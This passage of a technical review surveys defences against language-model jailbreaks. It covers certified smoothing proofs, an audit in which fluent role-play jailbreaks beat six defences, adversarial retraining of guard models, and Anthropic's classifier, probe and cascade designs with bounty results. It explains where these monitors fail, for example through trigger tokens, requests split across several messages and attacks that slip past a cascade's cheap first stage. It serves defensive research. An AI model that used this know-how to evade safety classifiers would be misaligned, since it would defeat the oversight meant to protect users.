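A guarantee based on randomly deleting tokens needs no assumption about how fragile an attack is. The classifier deletes random tokens from a text, labels what remains, repeats this many times and takes the most common label.

Suppose it deletes each token with probability $\delta$ and flags a bare request in a share $\mu$ of the trials. An attacker then inserts $r$ tokens. With probability $\delta^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the trial continues exactly as it would have for the bare request. The classifier therefore flags the altered request in at least a share

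$$\delta^r \mu$$

of the trials. As long as this is more than half, the majority label can't change. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.98$, the guarantee covers up to six inserted tokens, wherever the attacker puts them.

A larger $\delta$ gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the classifier less text to judge. A long article may still be recognisable with 90% of its words missing, but a short question is not. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts. It also proves that the guarantee holds under this varying rate, for deleted and replaced tokens as well as inserted ones.

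Compared with earlier methods, AdaptDel and an optimised version increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most two percentage points. The tests covered spam, unreliable news and two collections of reviews, but no jailbreaks. The method also used 4,000 trials to certify each text, which would take a lot of computation if the classifier were a large language model.

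Certification takes many trials because the classifier can only estimate $\mu$ from a sample. *Breaking the Assumptions* calculates that even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to establish a true majority at the usual 95% confidence level.

### A disputed certificate for chat models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies random removal to a chat model. Its method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, hides a random selection of the user's tokens, asks the model for a verdict and takes a majority vote over many selections. The researchers also trained the model to judge requests from partial text. They report that, with 70% of the tokens visible, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% and the method certified robustness to an average of 14.6 changed tokens.

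The certificate doesn't follow from their proof. If the user's text has $N$ tokens, the model sees $k$ of them, and an attacker changes $r$, then the changed tokens are all hidden with probability

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The proof requires the winning verdict to lead the other by more than $2(1-\rho)$, but the theorem states a lower threshold, $1-2\rho$. If the model is given 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is hidden 30% of the time, so $\rho = 0.3$ and the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4. Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1, so the proof certifies no changes at this setting.

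For example, a guarantee that covers every possible model has to cover one that gives the wrong verdict whenever its input contains a particular trigger token. If an attacker adds that token to the text, it is visible in 70% of the trials, which is enough to reverse the vote.

Insertions are a further problem because the proof compares two texts position by position. Adding one token near the beginning shifts every later token, so the two texts can differ almost everywhere.

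The measured fall in GCG's success rate doesn't depend on the theorem, so it may still be real. But it's unclear how much the defense worsens answers for ordinary users, because Cheng and colleagues report two different accuracies for the same model at the same setting on MMLU, a test of general knowledge: 94.1% in one place and 67.9% in another.

### The August 2026 audit of six defences

In August 2026, *Breaking the Assumptions* examined whether defences designed for machine-made insertions also work against role-play, invented scenarios and other attacks written in fluent prose. The researchers collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and predicted what would happen if that assumption failed. The audit produced 13,800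 records.

The last column of the table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded across the six models.

| Defence | How it works | Assumption that failed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters and takes a vote | A few changed characters break the attack | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | Removes tokens and checks what remains | Some removal leaves a bare harmful request | 13.2% |
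| Self-denoised smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps and takes a vote | Filling the gaps removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times and takes a vote | The attack doesn't survive rewording | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | Attacks are less probable than ordinary text | 11.5% |
| Sequential monitor | Adds up signs of harm over a conversation | Messages look more harmful once an attack starts | 42.1%, on different attacks |

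The perplexity filter failed most clearly. Across five limits and a total of 3,000 records, it detected no attacks by their perplexity. The jailbreaks were at least as fluent as ordinary prompts.

Erase-and-check had the same success rate whether the researchers removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens from the end, because the filter gave all the shortened versions of each prompt the same label. The audit did not fully test the original method, which tries every length up to a maximum, but removing up to half of a role-play prompt never exposed a request that the filter had missed.

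*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed replacing random typos with meaning-preserving changes such as paraphrases and summaries, which damage ordinary requests less. A paraphrase can destroy a gibberish suffix, which has no meaning to preserve. But rewriting failed against jailbreaks that work through their meaning, because a faithful paraphrase keeps that meaning intact. Self-denoised smoothing has a similar weakness, because the most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play.

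The small differences between success rates mean little. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the defences had nothing to improve there. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter only block prompts, so neither should make a model more willing to comply. Yet the success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. Variation between runs or errors by the automated judge may explain these increases, and could have affected the other results too.

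For the same reason, the audit's finding that defences can make models less safe needs more evidence. Its main example is Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but the audit made 30 such comparisons without adjusting for their number. Granite 4.1's drop from 56% to 28% with self-denoised smoothing is much less likely to be chance.

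The researchers tested the sequential monitor on attacks that spread a harmful request over four messages. The monitor keeps a running total $G_i$, and stops the conversation when the total reaches a limit:

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is positive if message $i$ looks more like part of an attack and negative if it looks more like ordinary conversation. Because each message looked innocent, the total rarely rose. The monitor missed 87.9% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks. It also raised an alarm in 15.1% of the other conversations. The audit counts these as false alarms, but the other conversations included failed attacks, where an alarm would be appropriate. The monitor's designers had not specified a stopping rule, so the researchers chose this one, and a different rule might do better.

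None of these results contradicts the proof behind erase-and-check. The proof applies to a request $P$ with an insertion of at most $d$ tokens, because removing the insertion recovers $P$. If an attacker rewords $P$ as $P'$, no removal recovers the original wording, and the proof guarantees only that

$$EC(P') \geq H(P')$$

The method blocks the reworded request if the filter already recognises it. Otherwise, the guarantee gives no protection, even if the filter would have flagged the original request every time.

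## Retraining detectors on attacks found by search

Erase-and-check cannot stop a reworded request that its filter doesn't recognise. Developers can improve the detector itself through adversarial training. They search for attacks that evade it, add them to its training data, and train it again. If the attacking program also adapts to each new version of the detector, this is called co-evolution.

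### The training loop

Each round has four steps:

1. A program alters harmful and harmless texts, looking for versions that the current detector misjudges.
2. Another program or a person checks the altered texts and labels them harmful or harmless.
3. The developers mix these texts with older examples and train the detector on the mixture.
4. The next round attacks the updated detector.

The loop approximately solves a minimax problem, which is how Dong and colleagues formulate adversarial machine learning in general:

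$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\big(G_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the detector with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is a text with the correct label $y$, and $B(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that keep its purpose. The loss $\ell$ is larger when the detector gives the correct label a lower probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss over these versions, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it.

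A search can't try every version of a prompt, so it may miss the strongest attack, and a low training loss doesn't show that the detector would catch it. Retraining also covers only the kinds of changes the search can make. If the search only adds suffixes, the detector isn't trained on reworded requests.

Labelling becomes harder as the detector improves. Suppose a program alters 1,000 harmful requests and makes 20 of them harmless. The detector correctly allows those 20 and misses 5% of the other 980, which is 49. If all 69 texts that got through are still labelled harmful, 29% of the labels are wrong. If the detector later misses only 1%, about 10 harmful texts get through with the 20 harmless ones, and two thirds of the labels are wrong. Training on these labels would teach the detector to block harmless text.

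### Why old attacks and harmless look-alikes stay in the data

In the invented spam filter, adding "agenda" to an advertisement lowered its score by 0.6. Suppose the filter's owner retrains it on 1,000 advertisements that contain "agenda" but no legitimate emails that do. The filter can then learn to treat "agenda" as a sign of spam and start blocking meeting invitations. If the training data also includes legitimate emails with the word, the filter has to rely more on the advertisement's other words.

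Suppose the spammer switches to "thesis", and the owner replaces the old advertisements in the training data with new ones. Retraining then lowers the weight of "agenda" again, because the word now appears only in legitimate emails, and the first attack works again. Researchers call this forgetting. The usual remedy is to keep old attacks in the training data or keep generating new examples of them.

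### Training on inserted tokens

Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024) trained a 66-million-parameter classifier on texts with added suffixes (*Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*). Most of the suffixes were random strings, which took less than 0.1 seconds each to make, compared with 61 to 102 seconds for a suffix optimised with GCG.

Even random suffixes, when added to the test texts, lowered the average F1 score of a classifier trained without them from 73.9 to 60.4. A version trained with random suffixes scored 73.5 on the original test texts and 73.4 on the texts with suffixes. In most of the training data, the suffixes appeared on both safe and unsafe texts, so the classifier couldn't use them to predict the label.

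The same classifier also stopped most GCG suffixes, although it had not trained on any. It reduced their success rate against three chat models from between 25.0% and 44.9% to at most 1.9%. But GCG had optimised the suffixes against the chat models, not the classifier, and the classifier had trained on harmful requests from the collection used in this test.

This was a single round of training, and the suffixes did not depend on the classifier's mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that their data covers only suffixes and suggest adding noise at random positions to cover more attacks.

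### Training on reworded requests

Most recent systems train on requests that a language model has reworded or disguised, with no separate string of inserted tokens. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attacking program and a guard model that improve against each other. The attacking program adds to a collection of ways to disguise requests, and got 99.7% of one benchmark's harmful requests past Qwen3Guard.

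The guard half starts from the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds. In each round, the program disguises harmful and harmless requests, stopping when the guard misjudges one or the program runs out of attempts. A separate language model discards disguised versions that no longer ask for the same thing or no longer deserve the same label. The guard then trains on the disguised requests $\tilde{x}$ together with the originals $x$, using the loss

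$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(G_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(G_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the guard gives the correct label. Qi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so both terms count equally. Suppose the guard gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for an original request and 0.2 for its disguised version. The losses are 0.11 and 1.61, so training mainly corrects the mistake on the disguised version. If this correction made the guard worse at judging the original, the second term would rise.

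Each round uses 500 texts, 450 of them harmless. After 20 rounds, the guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. About 40% of the gain came from one benchmark, S-Eval, where the rate rose from 52.0% to 90.0%. Another guard, YuFeng-XGuard, caught 92.0% on S-Eval without this training, so part of the gain came from fixing an unusual weakness in Qwen3Guard.

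In a harder test, the researchers applied 30 disguises to 100 harmful requests, using families of attack they had kept out of training. These attacks got past an early version of the guard 54% of the time and the final version 26% of the time. Against a guard trained on a fixed collection of 50 disguises, they still succeeded 49% of the time. The researchers tested every guard on the same texts, so an attacker who adapted to the final guard could probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

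### What an adapting attacker adds

Much of the benefit comes simply from training on attacks, even when the attacker does not adapt. Qi and colleagues tested this by training other guards on the same number of examples. A guard trained on a fixed set of disguised requests caught 89.6% of harmful prompts on average, achieving about half of the total improvement. Generating new examples against the current guard, but with a fixed set of 200 disguises, raised the average to 92.5%. The full loop, in which the disguises also evolve, reached 95.0%. The evolving attacker had produced the 200 disguises, so the comparison may understate what evolution contributed.

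In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in guards for AI agents that act through software tools. Their guard checks each proposed action against an organisation's policy, such as a limit on the size of bank transfers. On tests similar to the training data, ten rounds of training reduced attack success from 19.63% to 8.22%. With a fixed archive of attack strategies, the rate still fell to 10.84%, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on new strategies.

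The guard could also flag an action for verification without blocking it. The guard trained with the fixed archive failed to block 15 attacks that the guard trained with new strategies blocked, but it flagged 13 of them. When the researchers counted flags as blocks, the guard trained with the fixed archive missed one fewer attack than the guard trained with new strategies. The new strategies therefore mostly led the guard to block attacks that it would otherwise have flagged.

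Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) mainly studied code security in *Peer Pressure*, but they also tested co-evolution on jailbreaks. They trained four prompt-rewriting models against four seven-billion-parameter guards. A rewriter earned a reward only if the protected model gave a harmful answer, which prevented it from learning to write prompts that merely evaded the guards.

The best of these guards reduced attack success on 1,725 test prompts from 36.0% to 4.6%. Ordinary training on labelled examples had already brought it down to 9.2%. WildGuard, an existing guard of the same size, reduced attack success to 8.9%. About half of the prompts are harmless, so the rates among harmful prompts are roughly twice as high.

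Training one attacker and one guard against each other lowered the rate only to 8.2%, while an ensemble of four guards trained without co-evolution lowered it to 6.4%. According to Pahwa and colleagues, a single pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which neither learns much.

In a separate test, the fully trained attacker succeeded 18.6% of the time against a guard trained on a fixed attacker and 9.3% of the time against the co-evolved guard. The co-evolved guard had an advantage in this test because it had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker.

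### Early gains and a plateau

In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail that approves or rejects an agent's actions and explains each rejection in a message that an attacker can also read. Their training loop rewrites the guardrail's instructions without changing the model's parameters. Each training example pairs a harmful goal with a harmless one in the same setting.

Averaged over attackers from every round, attack success fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after its second. After two more updates it was no lower, and the researchers used the version from the second update. These figures come from the 65 pairs used for training, so they don't estimate success on new attacks. Each of the attacker's later updates raised its success against the current guardrail by between 1.6 and 4.7 points, or one to three pairs.

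The researchers also tested the guardrail on new scenarios, using the same models as in training. Attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time before the loop and 31.1% after it. The rate was 30.3% for a guardrail with no learned instructions, which gave the same uninformative refusal every time. The loop therefore made explanations almost as safe as uninformative refusals. It mainly benefited users, because the agent completed 68.4% of harmless tasks under attack, compared with 58.6% when the guardrail gave only the uninformative refusal.

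The next table compares training against a fixed attacker with training against an adapting one. The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| System and measure | Before the loop | Fixed attacker | Adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARWIN, harmful prompts caught | 84.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| AgentPolicyForge, attack success | 19.63% | 10.84% | 8.22% |
| FORK, attack success on new scenarios | 39.3% | 35.8% | 31.1% |

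An adapting attacker did better in every row, but the evidence for the size of the difference is limited. Shang et al. and Man et al. trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

### Preventing forgetting

Training a detector only against the latest attack can make it cycle between the same weaknesses. Suppose one version misses 60% of attack A and 10% of attack B, and the next misses 10% of A and 60% of B. The attacker switches to B. If training on B alone restores the first version's behaviour, the attacker can return to A, and neither side makes lasting progress. Both versions miss 35% of an equal mixture of the two attacks, so a detector can improve on the mixture only by lowering its average miss rate across A and B.

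FORK keeps every old version of the attacker and the guardrail. If $M_{ij}$ is the success rate of attacker $i$ against guardrail $j$, the loop chooses the mixture of attackers $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} M y$$

where $y$ is a mixture of guardrails. This selects the attackers that do best against the strongest available combination of defences. It also gives every old attacker a small chance of being chosen. When Man and colleagues used only the latest opponent, attack success on new scenarios rose from 31.1% to 36.2%.

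The other systems preserve old attacks in simpler ways. Shang and colleagues mix saved examples into each round. Qi and colleagues continue training from the previous guard, and their attacker keeps its older disguises.

Pahwa and colleagues tested for forgetting by running the final guard against earlier versions of the attacker. The version saved a quarter of the way through training succeeded 5.1% of the time, the version saved halfway through 6.4%, and the final version 9.3%. The guard could therefore still stop older tactics after learning to resist newer ones.

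### What retraining does to harmless requests

Harmless examples in the training data strongly affect how many ordinary requests a retrained guard blocks. Qi and colleagues measured this by removing harmless examples from DARWIN's training data and testing the guard on everyday questions from the PIQA benchmark and borderline but harmless requests from JailbreakBench.

| Harmless training data | Everyday questions allowed | Borderline requests allowed |
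|---|---|---|
| Original and disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Original only | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| None | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The guards trained on fewer harmless examples also caught more harmful prompts, so they would have scored better on a test that used only harmful prompts. The guard trained on all the harmless examples still blocked one in five borderline requests.

In AgentPolicyForge, training improved the guard's protection but also raised the share of harmless sessions with at least one blocked action from 3.55% to 7.48%. The trained guard was still better at distinguishing attacks from harmless activity. When flags for verification counted as blocks both before and after training, it missed fewer attacks and made fewer wrongful blocks.

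Retraining can increase wrongful blocks more outside the training environment. In a small test with simulated tools, the same training reduced attack success from 20.00% to 2.22%, but the rate of wrongful blocks rose by about 13 percentage points. Pahwa and colleagues tested their guarded system on 250 safe prompts designed to resemble unsafe ones, and its refusal rate rose only from 3.5% before co-evolution to 3.8% after. About 30% of their training examples were harmless requests, many of them easy to mistake for harmful ones.

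*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a guard that looks up stored attacks instead of retraining. Each stored entry describes when to block a harmful request and when to allow a harmless one that resembles it. In a test with AI agents, this guard refused 7% to 14% of harmless requests, while earlier guards refused 28% to 85%.

### Which attacks the loop covers

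A retraining loop can only teach a detector about the kinds of attack that its search produces and attacks that resemble them. Little of this training may carry over to other kinds, since attacks from unseen families still succeeded 49% of the time against the guard trained on DARWIN's fixed collection of 50 disguises. Some kinds of attack are also harder to learn than others. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard needed two updates to reach its best detection rate on some fixed jailbreak templates, but more for requests that were enciphered or translated into a less common language.

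The same limit applies to inserted tokens. DARWIN, FORK, AgentPolicyForge and the jailbreak experiment in *Peer Pressure* rely mainly on attacks written by language models, so their results don't show how well the finished detectors would resist a search that tries token after token, guided by the detector's score. Kim and colleagues trained on inserted tokens, but only at the end of a text, and did not test an attack on the classifier's own score. A developer who wants protection against both kinds of attack needs to include both in retraining and test the final detector with new searches of each kind.

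### Retraining a detector in daily use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update a guard with 1.7 billion parameters. Each round starts with failures collected from customers, the company's own testers, published research and live traffic. Staff confirm each new threat and gather at least 30 examples, from which language models generate about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless.

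The programs handle new disguises and new subjects differently. For a new disguise, the harmless texts use the same disguise, and 20% to 30% of them are deliberately hard to tell from harmful ones. For a new subject, such as gambling, all the harmless texts are about that subject. For example, a harmless text might be a question about how to avoid gambling losses, and its harmful counterpart a request for help with gambling.

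Ming and colleagues found that the deployed guard usually makes one kind of mistake on an unfamiliar threat, either missing most harmful texts or blocking most harmless ones. Training it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples doesn't correct this, because the guard already judges most of one group correctly. The system therefore selects more of the examples that the guard gets wrong. Reversing this selection made the updated guard worse.

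An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Until each update is ready, the existing guard remains vulnerable to the attack that prompted the update.

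## Layered detectors in deployed systems

While developers update one detector, another can catch some of the attacks that the first misses, so developers of leading models run several together. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of such a system, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The January 2025 version added almost a quarter to the cost of running the protected model, and the January 2026 version adds a small fraction of that.

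### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written set of rules, the "constitution", which lists content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of allowed content, the classifiers block too many harmless requests.

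Language models then turned the rules into training data:

1. A model with no training to refuse wrote requests for every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. The researchers varied the texts by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, while keeping their meaning.
4. A model that had received descriptions of known jailbreaks wrote new ones.

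The researchers also added harmless texts from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can add it to the rules and generate examples without waiting for real ones.

This data trained two classifiers. The input classifier scores the prompt before the protected model answers. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds the threshold. One form of training used the highest estimate so far,

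$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

where $z_s$ is the classifier's raw score at token $s$. This matches how the system works in use, because once it has stopped an answer, later tokens can't restart it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No report contained answers from the prototype to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody got it to answer more than six with about the same detail as an unprotected model.

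But the prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built another version from smaller models. The thousands of hours of human testing covered only the prototype. In an automated test, a model with the new classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. On Anthropic's real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million requests. They also raised the computing cost by 23.7%.

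One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so even a perfect classifier would not have blocked them. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) also mention bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

### Scoring the answer together with its prompt

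Further testing showed that the input and output classifiers could both miss harm that was recognisable only from the prompt and answer together. The output classifier had no access to the prompt, and some answers are ambiguous without it. For example, "Double the amount and wait an hour" could come from a bread recipe or from instructions for something dangerous.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt on its own. Then, as the protected model writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_{1:t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, an attack gets through only if

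$$s(x, y_{1:t}) \leq \tau \quad \text{at every point } t \text{ that the classifier checks}$$

An exchange classifier reads the prompt together with the answer, so an insertion that hides the prompt's aim may fail once the answer makes that aim clear. A possible drawback is that the classifier reads the attacker's insertion every time it scores the answer, which an output-only classifier never does. The researchers note that a developer could run an output-only classifier as well, but they tested the exchange classifier alone to keep the system simple.

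The change needed no special training because Anthropic's ordinary input classifiers also worked well on whole exchanges. The classifier stores its calculations for the prompt, so it doesn't repeat them for each batch. The new system still used about 50% more compute than the old one, because a larger model now processed the answers.

### A cheap classifier in front of a strong one

Most traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of it wastes computing power. In a cascade, a cheap classifier scores every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the strong one costs $c_2$, and the cheap one sends on a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

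$$C = c_1 + f c_2$$

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day. Running the strong classifier on all of them would cost $300, and running the cheap one would cost $100. If the cheap classifier sends 10% of the traffic on to the strong one, the cascade costs $100 + 0.1 \times 300 = 130$ dollars. If it sent two thirds on, the cascade would cost $300 and save nothing.

Anthropic's cascade had proportions similar to those in the example. The smaller classifier was about a third of the size of the strong one and used about a third of the compute. It passed about 10% of the traffic to the strong one and accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. However, a newer, more efficient strong classifier would have cut compute by a factor of three even without the cascade.

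If the lightweight classifier sends on a harmless exchange, the strong classifier can still allow it without the user noticing, but it can't block an attack it never receives. Suppose the lightweight classifier sends on 980 of 1,000 attacks and the strong one blocks 95% of those. The cascade then stops 931 attacks, and improving the strong classifier could never raise that number above 980.

For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the lightweight classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. An attacker still needs to get past only one of the two classifiers. But at this threshold, an insertion aimed at the lightweight classifier has to remove nearly all signs of harm, not just bring the score below a normal blocking threshold.

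### How a probe scores an unfinished answer

The cheap classifier made up most of the cascade's cost, so the researchers replaced it with a probe. The probe gives a raw score at every token:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the protected model's activations from all layers at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. The score $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

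A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The averaging window was $M = 16$ tokens long. Suppose 15 tokens have a raw score of −4 and one has a score of 12. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average over the window is −3, which gives about 5%. If all 16 tokens had a raw score of 2, the probability would be 88%.

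The window also prevents the dilution that occurs when a probe averages over a whole text. Suppose the 16 tokens that score 2 are part of a 1,600-token answer whose other tokens all score −4. Averaging over the whole answer gives a probability of about 2%, while the window containing the harmful passage still gives 88%. Windows much longer or shorter than 16 tokens worked less well.

In use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores that gives recent tokens more weight. This requires storing only one number per conversation, while a sliding window would require storing the last 16 scores.

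Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, because half of its labels say "harmful". The researchers instead weighted the loss at each position by

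$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the last position gets 99% of the weight. The probe can then give the shared paragraph a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm, which matters because a single alarm stops the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak Anthropic's models. With thresholds that blocked 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. That probe did better than the cascade's lightweight classifier and almost as well as the strong one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks were a fixed set, so the test didn't measure how the probe would do against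 an adaptive attack.

The researchers calculate that a probe on every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Why a probe and an external classifier catch different attacks

The researchers also measured how similarly the detectors ranked the jailbreak attempts. The two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the stronger of the two. All three detectors were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from what each takes as input.

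An external classifier has its own tokeniser and parameters, so it can misclassify a passage that the protected model interprets correctly. A probe uses the activations that the protected model computes while interpreting the request and writing the answer. An insertion that disrupted this interpretation would often make the answer worse too.

But the probe only adds up weighted activations. An external classifier passes the text through many layers trained for this one task, so it may recognise patterns that a weighted sum misses. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not identify which features each detector relied on.

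As their less similar rankings would suggest, the probe and the strong classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two external classifiers together. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test attacks, which slightly overstates the combinations' performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to an external classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

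$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The table uses invented scores to show how this works. The probe sends on any exchange it scores above −2, and the system blocks an exchange if its combined score is above 0.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that misleads the classifier | 4 | −2 | 1.30 | Blocked |
| Attack that partly misleads the probe | −1 | 4 | 1.25 | Blocked |
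| Attack that fully misleads the probe | −3 | Not run | None | Allowed |
| Harmless question about chemistry | −1.5 | 1 | −0.38 | Allowed |

In the third row, the external classifier never ran. If it had run and also given a score of 4, the combined score would have been 0.15, enough to block the attack. The classifier can correct the probe's mistakes only on exchanges that the probe already flags as somewhat suspicious.

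Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the classifier would process 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the system would block 500. At the invented prices used above, the cost would fall from $130 to about $16.50, because the probe is nearly free. This matches the reported saving of roughly eightfold over the earlier cascade.

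### What the paid testers found

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight test questions. It also shows how much computation each system uses relative to the older one, and the share of real traffic it refuses.

| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Relative cost | Refusals |
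|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the older system's overhead was close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the protected model.

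The evidence on robustness is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. If a query were as likely to find a vulnerability in the exchange classifier as in the older system, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 found in the two systems about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older system, they would have had eight or fewer only about 4% of the time. The results therefore suggest that the newer designs are more robust as a group, but they don't show which of the three is best.

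Even this calculation treats queries as independent, although one skilled tester can send thousands of related ones. Anthropic also changed the tests for the cascade and the final system by replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with grading criteria, and increasing the rewards for universal jailbreaks. Better-informed testers might find more vulnerabilities, and the new questions might be easier or harder to get answers to.

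The protected models also differed, and a model that refuses more requests on its own makes any detector look better. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison between the older system and the exchange classifier much, because the 2025 work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

The time needed to find an attack doesn't increase steadily from one system to the next. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the older system to answer all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. They found one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none on the cascade, but the five high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of only 33 hours each.

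Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions. The same had been true of the cascade in its own bounty programme, yet experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A universal jailbreak for the final system may therefore exist even though paid testers didn't find one.

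Most of the fall in refusals also seems to have come before exchange classifiers, cascades or probes were added. The researchers compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the cascade did. Some of these refusals were presumably correct, so none of the figures is a false-positive rate.

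### Anthropic's safeguards in autumn 2026

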